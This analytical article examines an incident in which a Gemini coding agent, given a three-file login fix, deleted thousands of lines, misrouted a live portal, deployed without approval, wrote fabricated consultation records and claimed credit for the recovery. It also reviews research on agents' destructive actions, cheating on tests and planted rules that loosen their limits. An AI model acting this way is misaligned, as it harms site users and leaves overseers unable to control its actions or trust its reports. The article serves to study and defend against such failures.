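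Rejection is only loosely related to overreach, since reviewers also turn down duplicates and changes that fail the tests, and sometimes they just lose interest. Medians also don't show rare disasters. But if 3.5 Flash had regularly answered small requests with changes of this size, the portal incident would hardly have been news. Either the model failed in a rare way or something about this project led it to make such a large change.

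### Overriding a specific warning

The most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. This happened in 49.49% of the episodes from command-line tools, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, and in 32.26% of those from code editors. Tang and colleagues concluded that in about three quarters of these cases the agent had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it. One developer wanted only to allow empty values in a single database column, but the agent expanded the change into a full migration workflow. The portal's developer also received a migration script without requesting one.

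Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, but a growing share of them were about agents breaking instructions. Agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at staying within limits.

Putting a prohibition in a project's instructions often helps but isn't reliable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports that adding a written rule against editing locked files stopped two of three models from editing them, but the third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 cases.

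The model in that experiment received the rule, but the portal's agent may never have read memory.md, so the charge that it overrode the warning is serious but unproven. If it didn't read the file, the remaining criticism is that it failed to look for project notes before editing live routing, as a careful programmer would have.

### Guessing a name instead of looking it up

There is less research on this failure. The closest category in the study by Tang and colleagues is "premature action", where an agent acts on a plausible idea of the project without confirming it. They found that this led to 41% of the episodes in which an agent misdiagnosed a technical problem. For example, an agent might blame stale cached files for a build failure when the cause was a specific source file. Inventing a service name is a similar mistake, but they give no separate figure for it.

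The portal's agent had two easy ways to avoid the mistake. It could have left the existing name alone, which was the right choice for a security fix. If it had reason to doubt the name and had access to the Google Cloud account, it could have listed the project's services with one command, which would have taken seconds and changed nothing on the live site.

It is an inference that the agent guessed the name, since it could have copied an outdated one from somewhere in the project. Copying would be a more understandable mistake than making a name up, but checking the list before publishing the new routing would have caught either mistake.

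### Developers' tests of destructive actions

AI companies treat destructive behaviour as something they can train a model out of, which lends some support to blaming the model. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across the user's edits. During training, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reversing them. It also built a new test for destructive actions to check whether the training had worked. OpenAI noted that an innocent request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that delete work.

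Failure rates can differ widely between models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that on a test of destructive actions in live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the reckless behaviour it had seen in earlier versions of Mythos Preview came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. This explanation is also the most natural reading of the portal's deletions and routing change, since nothing in the developer's account suggests that the agent was trying to do harm.

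Later results are mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in the company's overall assessment of behaviour.

None of these figures is for a Gemini model, and each company wrote its own test, so they can't show how 3.5 Flash would have scored. But they make it harder to argue that any model would have done the same, because on Anthropic's test one model failed about 30 times as often as another from the same company.

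### Gray Swan's cheating tests

Recent numbers on Google's models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

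| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker data in the last row isn't enough to judge the portal's agent, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon both came out after the incident. The gap between them also shows that the Gemini name is a poor guide to how a model behaves. Gemini 3.8 Flash is more closely related to 3.5 Flash, but a company can make a model's behaviour much better or worse between versions.

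The test also measures a different behaviour. Cheating here mostly means taking a shortcut to satisfy a task's scoring without doing the work properly, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Deleting thousands of unrelated lines doesn't obviously help an agent pass a security check.

There is some overlap, because Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In a scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That is much closer to what the portal's developer described.

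The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the broader argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, and a high score is a good reason to supervise Gemini 3.8 Flash closely, but it is weak evidence about one day's work by an earlier model.

### What standing instructions can explain

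Defenders of the model can reply that a model's behavior depends on its instructions, and this model had received some bad ones. The general point is well supported. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, one short request to preserve the original code cut extra editing by about a third.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested instructions about scope more directly by giving agents harmless requests and recording whether they did anything beyond what was asked. One request was to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish but also the only copy of a live system's credentials, and several agents deleted the credentials. In 76 scenarios run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they gave each request with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage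 points, depending on the model. The effect may be smaller in general, because for one of the models it fell from 17.1 points to 2.6 in a larger set of scenarios that also varied several other things.

The software around the model made an even bigger difference. Across the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. In Gemini CLI, the rates were 10.0% to 13.1% with three non-Google models. Blaming the model alone doesn't explain why the same model went out of scope so much more often in one tool than in another.

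Both experiments tested instructions that restrict an agent, whereas the rule package reportedly loosened the agent's limits. It would be surprising if loosening them had no effect, but neither experiment measured how large that effect would be.

The reply best explains why the agent exceeded its task. An agent told to act without approval has fewer occasions to show the developer an oversized plan, and it may take that instruction as encouragement to do more. Even so, as far as anyone has reported, the model chose to delete shop templates. The reply also partly explains why the warning was overridden, if the package's rules conflicted with the project's notes.

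The agent's reported instructions do little to explain why it guessed the service's name. The rule about retrying failed deployments might have pushed it to try something new, but didn't require a new name. Even under orders never to ask for approval, the agent could have looked up the service, since that doesn't need anyone's approval.

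## The view that the third-party rule package was at fault

The developer put much of the blame on the rule package. The developer said it came from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and had a name resembling Google's Antigravity. On this view, the model mostly followed its instructions, which were bad.

Löw makes the strongest claim, that the model itself had not failed and that a "compromised" package had influenced it. "Compromised" means that an attacker had tampered with the package, but nobody has published evidence of tampering. The AI Incident Database entry more neutrally describes the agent as operating with a third-party "autonomy rule pack".

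### What the rules told the agent to do

Bondarev and Löw both report four instructions:

- skip confirmation prompts
- deploy every successful build to the live site
- retry failed deployments without consulting anyone
- rewrite the rule files themselves when necessary

The developer also reported a rule requiring consultation files.

The rule about successful builds is the riskiest on a live site, because it treats a successful build as proof that a change is safe. The portal's code would have built normally even with the wrong service name.

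The consultation rule fits badly with the other rules. An agent that isn't allowed to consult anyone can only write in the file that no review happened or make one up.

The agent also had permission to rewrite the rules, so some of those the developer found afterwards may have come from the agent rather than the package. Comparing the project's rule files with the published package would show which rules came from outside, but neither Bondarev nor Löw mentions such a comparison.

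### "Never ask" against "ask three questions"

The developer also said that two of the rules contradicted each other. One barred the agent from ever asking, and the other required it to ask three questions before starting. According to the developer, the agent followed the more forcefully worded rule.

Contradictions like this can persist because the software that passes rule files to the model doesn't check them for conflicts. According to *Rules & Configuration*, an unofficial guide on agentpedia.codes, Antigravity adds narrower rules to broader ones without replacing them. The model therefore receives both instructions and has to choose between them.

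Several collections of instructions for Antigravity contain the three-question rule, under the name "Socratic Gate". skills.sh's *brainstorming*, a page in a directory of such instructions, reproduces one version in full, headed "mandatory" and decorated with stop signs. Under this version, the agent must not start coding until it has asked at least three questions, about purpose, users and scope, and received a reply. For updates or changes, it has to confirm the scope. When something fails, it is supposed to explain the error and let the user choose what to do.

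If this was the rule in the developer's project, the package contained an instruction that might well have prevented the incident. An agent that stopped to confirm the scope would have learned that the job covered three files. This would also make it harder to believe that the agent followed the other rule because it was more forceful, since a mandatory rule with stop signs could hardly be more forceful.

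A simpler possibility is that the agent never read the gate, in which case its wording had little to do with the outcome. In these collections, the gate is a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent normally opens only when a task seems to call for it. Until then, the agent sees only a short description. Tessl, another directory, gives one version's description as "Socratic questioning protocol + user communication", which an agent fixing login checks could easily pass over. A rule file that said never to ask, however, would have been among the agent's instructions from the start.

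Similarly, the agent may not have seen the developer's own warning about the routing, which was in memory.md. The project files that agentpedia.codes lists as rules are GEMINI.md, AGENTS.md and the files in the .agent/rules folder. If the agent ran in Antigravity and no other file pointed to memory.md, it could have started work with all of the package's rules but without the developer's notes.

### The npm package antigravity-ide

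The real package that partly matches the developer's account, antigravity-ide, has the description "The Ultimate AI-Powered IDE for 10x Engineers". An IDE is a program in which developers write and test code. The description is misleading because, according to the package's own documentation, which Socket reproduces, the package is not an editor.

The antigravity-ide package mainly installs text. A developer types one command, picks one of three sizes in a set-up wizard, and gets a GEMINI.md file plus a folder of rules, skills and roles for specialist agents. Version 4.3.3 had 16 rules, 573 skills and about 669,000 lines in 10,900 files, according to the documentation in *pkg:antigravity ide*. Hardly anyone would read all of that before using it, although the 16 rules alone should be manageable.

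The package is young and little used. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, showed its GitHub repository as three weeks old when version 4.2.1 was current, which puts its creation in late January or February 2026. Its author, who uses the name Dokhacgiakhoa, then released new versions quickly. The security company Snyk lists 81 versions, including seven from 13 February and a last one from 21 March. Snyk also reports an average of 185 downloads a week, somewhat more than Socket's count.

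Snyk knew of no vulnerabilities in the package but marked it "Security review needed". Neither finding is much evidence about the rules, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in code, and an instruction to deploy without asking is an ordinary sentence in a text file. Tessl rates the package's skills individually. Of 25 on one page of its list, 17 passed, five carried a suggestion to review them first, one had no rating, and two were rated "Critical". Those two were a guide to running Unix tools on Windows and a guide to testing websites for weak logins. Neither sounds like anything in the developer's account.

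Only the package's name links it to the incident. Nobody appears to have compared its rules with the ones the developer found, and neither Bondarev nor Löw gives the exact name of the developer's package. Antigravity-ide has Vietnamese documentation, and skills.sh shows that it includes the three-question gate, but those features don't identify it as the developer's package. The same gate appears in skills.sh's listing for antigravity-kit, by a different author, and aimcp.info's *brainstorming* describes it in Antigravity-Workflows, by a third author.

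Antigravity-kit may be the better candidate in one respect. Its gate includes a "Memory Check" labelled 2026.5.13, which looks like a date one week before the incident, and the developer's project had a memory.md file. This could easily be a coincidence, because many projects keep notes for their agents. But the makers of these collections clearly share text, which would also explain how Turkish trigger phrases ended up among Vietnamese rules.

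The maintainer of antigravity-ide doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the story, and there is no sign that npm took action. Snyk still listed the package about two months after its last release, but that was around the time of the incident, which is too early to show much about npm's response. Without confirmation that this was the package involved, npm had little reason to remove it and the maintainer had no definite claim to answer.

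### Whether "malicious" is fair

Löw calls the package "manipulated", and Bondarev writes that it was designed to be confused with Google's branding. If antigravity-ide was the package, the dates are evidence against part of this account.

Google had launched Antigravity in November 2025, so the author must have known the name and was probably happy to borrow it. But the author can't have copied the full name "Antigravity IDE" from Google, because the package was public by February 2026 and Google did not offer a separate product by that name until it split Antigravity up in May. Before that, as Google describes it, Antigravity was an agent manager integrated with an IDE.

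People could still have confused the two. Malcolm_Khong's post on Google's forum, *Is Gemini suitable for coding on Antigravity IDE?*, apparently predates the split and already used that name for Google's program. The risk of confusion rose sharply in the week of the incident. Google's version comes from Google's download page, so anyone who typed `npx antigravity-ide`, the usual way to run an npm package, to get it would have received the third party's rules. There is no evidence that the developer did this, but it would be an innocent way to end up with the rules.

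The rules have been called "hidden" partly because their folder is named .agent, and many systems hide files and folders whose names begin with a dot. The antigravity-ide documentation otherwise advertises the rules openly, which is unusual for malicious instructions. It includes a diagram of the folder and the claim that the package "injects professional engineering standards directly into your AI's brain".

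Instructions that make agents more independent are not unusual either. Google has a tutorial, available in Korean, on using text files to set up a team of agents that takes a project from specification to deployment.

The claim that the package was compromised has even less support. An attacker would have needed to alter a release, and the last release of antigravity-ide came on 21 March, two months before the incident. *Dokhacgiakhoa*, a profile of the author on the directory SkillsMP, gives the same date for the last update to the repository. According to the documentation, the builds are also digitally signed, which helps users check where a package came from. None of this rules out an earlier hijacking, but nobody has reported one.

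If the developer described the rules accurately, "reckless" would be a fairer word, because someone who publishes a rule to deploy without asking doesn't know whether the reader's project is a toy or a company's live site.

### Research on rule files and conflicting instructions

The developer's diagnosis can be right only if rule files have a real effect on what agents do, and they do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on real programming tasks with and without a file of project instructions. The agents generally followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't.

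The files also made agents explore and test more, which raised costs by about a fifth. Files written by developers slightly increased the share of tasks solved, while files written by language models slightly reduced it. So a large set of third-party instructions can make an agent do more work without improving its results, but reading more files and running more tests is very different from deleting 28,745 lines.

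Malcolm_Khong complained that Gemini "struggles to follow rules and global guidelines". One beginner's impression is much weaker evidence than an experiment, but anyone who holds this view still has to explain why the portal's agent would follow a stranger's rules and yet disregard the developer's request for a small fix. The best answer is probably that a rule such as "never ask" is very easy to obey, because the agent only has to carry on.

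Experiments on contradictory instructions make the reported conflict believable. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li, Mu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models tasks with two formatting demands that could not both be met, such as writing in different languages. They put one demand in the system message, which is supposed to take priority, and the other in the user's message. Even the best model obeyed the system message less than half the time. The models tended to favour certain kinds of demand regardless of which had priority. Presenting a demand as coming from an authority or an expert influenced them more than putting it in the system message.

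That last result is the best support for the idea that a forceful rule can win, but it is indirect, because sounding authoritative is not quite the same as being emphatic. The portal's two rules also had no clear ranking, unlike those in the experiment. They reportedly came from the same package, so even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

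The more direct evidence on emphasis is mixed. In its prompting advice for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic warns that wording such as "CRITICAL" and "MUST", which developers had used to get older models to act, can make the newer model act too readily. It recommends plainer language. This advice comes from the company's experience with its own models and is not a controlled study.

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled tests in which models were threatened or offered tips before answering difficult questions. This made no consistent difference to overall accuracy, but it sometimes changed the results on individual questions a lot, in either direction. The tests measured whether models answered correctly, not which of two orders they obeyed. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about explaining a single episode by the wording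 of the rules, since the same rules might have produced a different choice on another run.

The number of rules is an unlikely explanation. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best models followed 68% of the instructions when given all 500, and did much better with short lists. Including a word is easier than obeying a rule about deployment, but antigravity-ide, if that was the package, had only 16 rules in its latest version.

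None of these experiments used Gemini 3.5 Flash or tested a "never ask" rule alongside an "ask first" rule. A researcher could do this fairly easily by putting both rules in a copy of a small project, requesting a security fix many times, and varying which rule has the stronger wording and which one the agent reads first. If the agent's choice depended on the wording, the developer would probably be right, but if it depended on the order or the type of file, the simpler explanation about loading would be more plausible.

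### Which events the rules explain

Assuming that the rules said what the developer reports, they account for some parts of the incident much better than others.

| Event | Relevant rule | How well the rule explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent published changes without approval | Skip prompts; deploy successful builds | Very well |
| It tried again after the first deployment | Retry without consulting anyone | Well, if the second commit was a failed repair |
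| It wrote consultation records | Write consultation files | Explains why the files exist, but only partly why they were false |
| It deleted 28,745 lines | None reported | Poorly |
| It sent visitors to the wrong service | None reported | Poorly |
| It claimed credit for the recovery | None reported | Poorly |

The rules explain how a bad change reached the public better than they explain the rest of the incident. Without them, the agent would more likely have stopped at the pull request. Antigravity's own permission settings might also have stopped it, depending on how the developer had configured them.

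But an agent with the same rules could have added the login checks, changed nothing else and deployed a correct fix without asking. The developer might then never have noticed the package.

This makes Löw's view that the package was to blame and the model had not failed too generous to the model. His view would be more convincing if the rule files contained an unreported instruction, such as one to remove unused code or to rename services to a standard pattern. Collections like these include coding standards, and an agent that applied a "clean code" rule too strictly might well start by deleting an old shop template.

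## The view that the developer's set-up was at fault

The model and the rule package may have contributed, but the agent could take the portal down only because it had a way to change the live site. Commenters on the Reddit thread, including the one who questioned running agents on live systems at all, blamed the person who had given it that access. Bondarev calls the commenters blunt, but neither Bondarev nor Löw names any of them. The commenters may have been thinking of the start-up PocketOS, whose production database an agent had wiped the month before.

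Their case doesn't depend on Gemini being unusually bad. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads an agent to make a change that would break the site, and a team gives its agents 20 tasks a day, or 5,000 in a working year of 250 days. If nothing stops those changes from reaching the live site, the chance of at least one outage in the year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. With a model ten times as reliable, it is still about 39%. These rates are invented, and real mistakes tend to cluster, but small risks clearly add up when people use agents all day, and the person who gives an agent access to the live site can foresee this.

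The criticism is that the developer skipped ordinary precautions. Human programmers also break live sites, and most of the usual safeguards existed before coding agents did.

The developer did take one precaution, the warning in memory.md, but it worked only if the agent read it and complied. Löw writes that the planted rules "effectively bypassed existing safeguards", which, if true, counts against the set-up. A text file can contain an instruction not to ask for approval, but it can't approve a pull request on GitHub or give the agent a password. Any safeguard that such a file could defeat must have relied on the agent's cooperation.

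### Five safeguards applied to the portal

In this hypothetical, the developer repeats the request with the same rule package in the project, and the agent attempts the same edits, but the project has one extra safeguard. The times are rough estimates for a small project.

| Safeguard | Stops the mass deletion? | Stops the outage? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reviewer | Yes | Probably, if the routing change is in the same pull request | A few minutes per small change |
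| Limit on files and deletions | Yes | Only if the routing change is in the same pull request | An hour to set up, then seconds |
| Check that the service exists | No | Yes, if the name is truly missing | An hour to set up, then seconds |
| Test copy of the site | Only if a page visibly breaks | Usually | Half a day to set up, then 10 to 20 minutes per change |
| Credentials that cannot deploy | No, but keeps it off the live site | Yes | An hour or two to set up, then a few minutes per release |

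GitHub can require someone other than the author to approve a pull request before it is merged. A reviewer expecting a login fix in three files would have seen 340 files and 28,745 deletions and sent the pull request back, along with the migration script. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 57% said they paid more attention to unnecessarily large or complex changes when a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code.

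The routing change would have been much easier to miss if the agent had submitted it separately. About half of the developers in the same survey found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The invented consultation records could also have reassured a reviewer who didn't know they were fake.

Reading 70 lines takes a few minutes, but reviews of agents' code can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a developer who works alone needs a separate account for the agent in order to approve the agent's pull requests.

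A script can check every pull request with `git diff --shortstat`, which counts the files changed and lines deleted, and block any that touches more than, say, 20 files or deletes more than 500 lines. The agent's pull request was 17 times the file limit and 57 times the deletion limit. A routing change on its own would pass, since it edits one line of one file, and so would three short consultation records.

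The limit will sometimes block legitimate work, such as adding a new lock file, so a human needs a way to override it, which the agent must not have. One of the planted rules let the agent rewrite its own rule files, and if it could also edit the script, it could raise the limit.

Before each release, a script can check that the named service exists. It reads the service name from firebase.json and looks it up with `gcloud run services describe`, which takes a few seconds. If the name is unknown, Google Cloud returns an error and the script stops the release. If the agent did what Löw describes, this check would have prevented the whole outage.

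Firebase is already supposed to make this check, so a better script would also request the portal's login page from the named service and continue only if it received the page. Neither version of the script would catch the deletions, the migration script or the false records.

**A staging site** is a test copy of the site at a separate address. The agent's version runs there first, so only the developer sees the 404 errors. If the staging site has its own database, the migration script can't damage real data either.

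A staging site can miss mistakes in any setting that differs from the live site. It normally has its own Cloud Run service with its own name, so the agent could get that name right and the live one wrong, and the mistake would show up only after release. Deleted shop templates would probably go unnoticed too, because no page needs them. Staging is also the slowest of the five, because somebody has to keep the copy up to date, wait for each build and click through the pages.

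Commands that an agent runs on a developer's computer normally use whatever accounts the developer is logged in to. A developer can instead give the agent an account that can push code to a branch but can't merge it into the live branch or publish anything to Firebase or Cloud Run. The merge restriction is needed because, on a service like App Hosting, merging code into the live branch also releases it.

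With such an account, the agent can still try to follow the rule about deploying every successful build, but Google Cloud rejects the deployment. Retries fail for the same reason. The huge pull request still appears on GitHub, but it doesn't harm visitors there. The drawback is that a person has to start each release, so the agent can't publish an urgent repair at night.

If the developer could have had only one of the five, this one would have protected visitors best. It works no matter how the wrong name got into the file, and it doesn't require anyone to notice the mistake in time, as long as the person who starts the release doesn't let the same change through.

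None of the five stops an agent from writing a false review file. But a required reviewer can make the file useless, because GitHub keeps its own record of who approved a pull request. An automated check for that record, rather than for a file, is also much harder to pass with false evidence.

The developer seems to have drawn a different lesson. Bondarev and Löw report that the developer blamed the rule package, but they report no advice from the developer about permissions or reviews. The developer's only known remedy was to switch to another coding tool, where an agent with the same logins could break the portal in the same way. Löw passes on a recommendation from unnamed industry observers for strict sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment), human approval and a separation between agents and live deployment.

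### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

Amazon has made the same argument as the commenters about an incident of its own. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that the interruption lasted 13 hours in mid-December 2025 and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

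Employees also said the agent had that much power because Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to the newspaper's text as reproduced in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only one of 39 regions and only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

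Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. Its statement doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions could have done that too, but most would have looked for a less destructive fix first. "User error" is also vague, because in a large company the engineer who starts the agent may not be the person who configured its access. The portal's developer may well have done both, so "user error" fits that case better.

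A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, complained that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. So regardless of their views on the AI, Amazon and its critics both thought a second person should have been involved.

They still disagree about how many outages there were. The employee counted at least two, and other employees confirmed an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may be about what counts as an AWS outage.

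### How people approve agents' actions

Telling developers to supervise their agents assumes they will keep paying attention, and there is now a lot of evidence that they don't. Löw reports that many engineers who described similar incidents on Reddit had approved several permission prompts without fully reading them.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. So a developer can read every line of a login fix and then, without a close look, let the agent run a command that takes the site down.

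Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it can't show cause and effect.

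*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits through interviews and a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But 76.6% said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

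Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used this result to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than someone with a live portal, so developers working on their own projects would probably do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes didn't change.

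The wording of the prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. At the portal, a request to run `firebase deploy` would have looked routine, and the developer could not have seen from the command alone that the routing had changed.

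Actions that look helpful are also hard to refuse. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals, including a call to an airport that nobody had requested. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of this overreach. Deleting an unused shop template is a similar action, since a busy developer might welcome the tidying.

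People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The comparison is loose, because most prompts are for harmless commands and a user may reject a plan over taste. Still, a plan that listed 340 files would have been much easier to refuse than a long series of separate edits.

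### How people review agents' code

A required reviewer is a stronger safeguard than a permission prompt, but many projects merge code without one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests and 30.5% of its human pull requests with no human review.

Code review doesn't always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among the agent pull requests that got any review in the projects it examined, 57.63% were reviewed only by other AI agents and 8.08% only by humans. These figures probably understate human review, because some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. But a team that lets one agent approve another's work shouldn't count that as human approval.

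The evidence on how closely people review agents' code is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of humans'. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than human ones. Both can be true if a minority of agent pull requests attract long discussions. Some of the extra comments are just instructions to the agent, which made up about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

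The most likely reason for cursory reviews is the amount of code that agents produce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with that output. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that people had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

### Tools sold on less supervision

The companies that make coding agents encourage these habits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents frequent approval requests as a drawback because "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". When Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several plans, it advertised that business customers using it produced about 25% more pull requests. In the same announcement, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but developers who bought the tool so they could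 leave it unattended may not read that advice. Google's choice of default settings for Antigravity raises a similar question about who is to blame.

This defence works well for a developer who clicked through a prompt, but less well for one who gave the agent the power to deploy. Reading prompts takes attention hundreds of times a day, whereas a developer can choose the agent's account once, before starting work. This kind of precaution is common, since 53% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they restricted what their agents could access. Nobody has published the portal's permissions, but if the agent was using the developer's own login, the developer bears a fair share of the responsibility for the outage. They bear much less for the deletions and the invented records, which could also have happened in a well-protected project.

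Restricting access can also reduce the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly, which for the portal would have meant keeping the deployment credentials outside the sandbox.

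## The view that Google's product design was at fault

The developer controlled what the agent could access, but the maker of a coding tool decides when an agent has to stop and ask for approval. The case against Google rests on the principle that text in a project should never be able to switch off the approval requirement, because approval is supposed to be the user's own decision. Colleagues, templates and npm packages can all add files to a project, and the user may not have read most of them.

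This criticism applies only if the agent ran in Antigravity, which is likely but unconfirmed.

### How Antigravity loads rule files

Antigravity adds the text of rule files to the model's context, the material the model reads before it responds. According to *To train Antigtavity*, a thread on Google's forum, this happens automatically for every prompt, and rules are on by default. A rule file can therefore affect the agent even if the user has never opened it. Workflows, which are saved prompts, normally run only when the user types a slash and the workflow's name.

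Rule files written by other people are a normal part of teamwork. Chromium, Google's browser project, keeps shared ones in its code, and its *Agent Rules* encourages developers to put their personal rules in the same folder. Git ignores everything in that folder except a few specified files. In a project set up this way, a rule file added there by a package would not appear in a pull request, so reviewers would miss it.

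Google's tutorials don't describe a step where the user approves a new rule file. Antigravity could show a notice with the file's text when it first loads the file. A developer who saw an instruction to deploy every successful build would probably have asked where it came from.

Agentpedia notes that the command-line version reads both GEMINI.md and AGENTS.md, but that Google hasn't documented which takes precedence if they conflict. A developer who put a warning in one file couldn't know whether an instruction in the other would override it.

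### Settings and defaults in May 2026

Permission settings belong to the application, and the user changes them in a menu. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, as it stood on 23 May 2026, lists three options for terminal commands:

- **Off:** the agent asks before every command, except those on the user's allow list.
- **Auto:** the agent decides whether to ask.
- **Turbo:** the agent runs every command without asking, except those on the user's deny list.

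A separate policy for the agent's plans offers a similar choice between always asking, letting the agent decide and never asking. By default, the agent could open only the project's files and Antigravity's own folder.

This page may have been out of date. In *Terminal allow list doesn't work?*, a user of version 1.23.2, which came out before the May update, calls the cautious command setting "Request Review" instead of "Off".

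The defaults are harder to establish. Users picked a bundle of settings when they first opened Antigravity. *Google Antigravity*, a set-up guide from the week before the incident, lists four modes: secure, review-driven, agent-driven and custom. The recommended choice was the review-driven mode, which required approval before running commands. The agent-driven mode never required it. According to Coding Blocks, the recommended choice at the launch in 2025 had been a middle option, "Agent-assisted development", so Google seems to have become more cautious.

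It is less clear which setting applied if a user didn't choose one. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept* (2026) includes older text from March that lists Auto as the default for commands, but the site now warns that it couldn't verify several of the setting names in that text. Google's page doesn't list a default.

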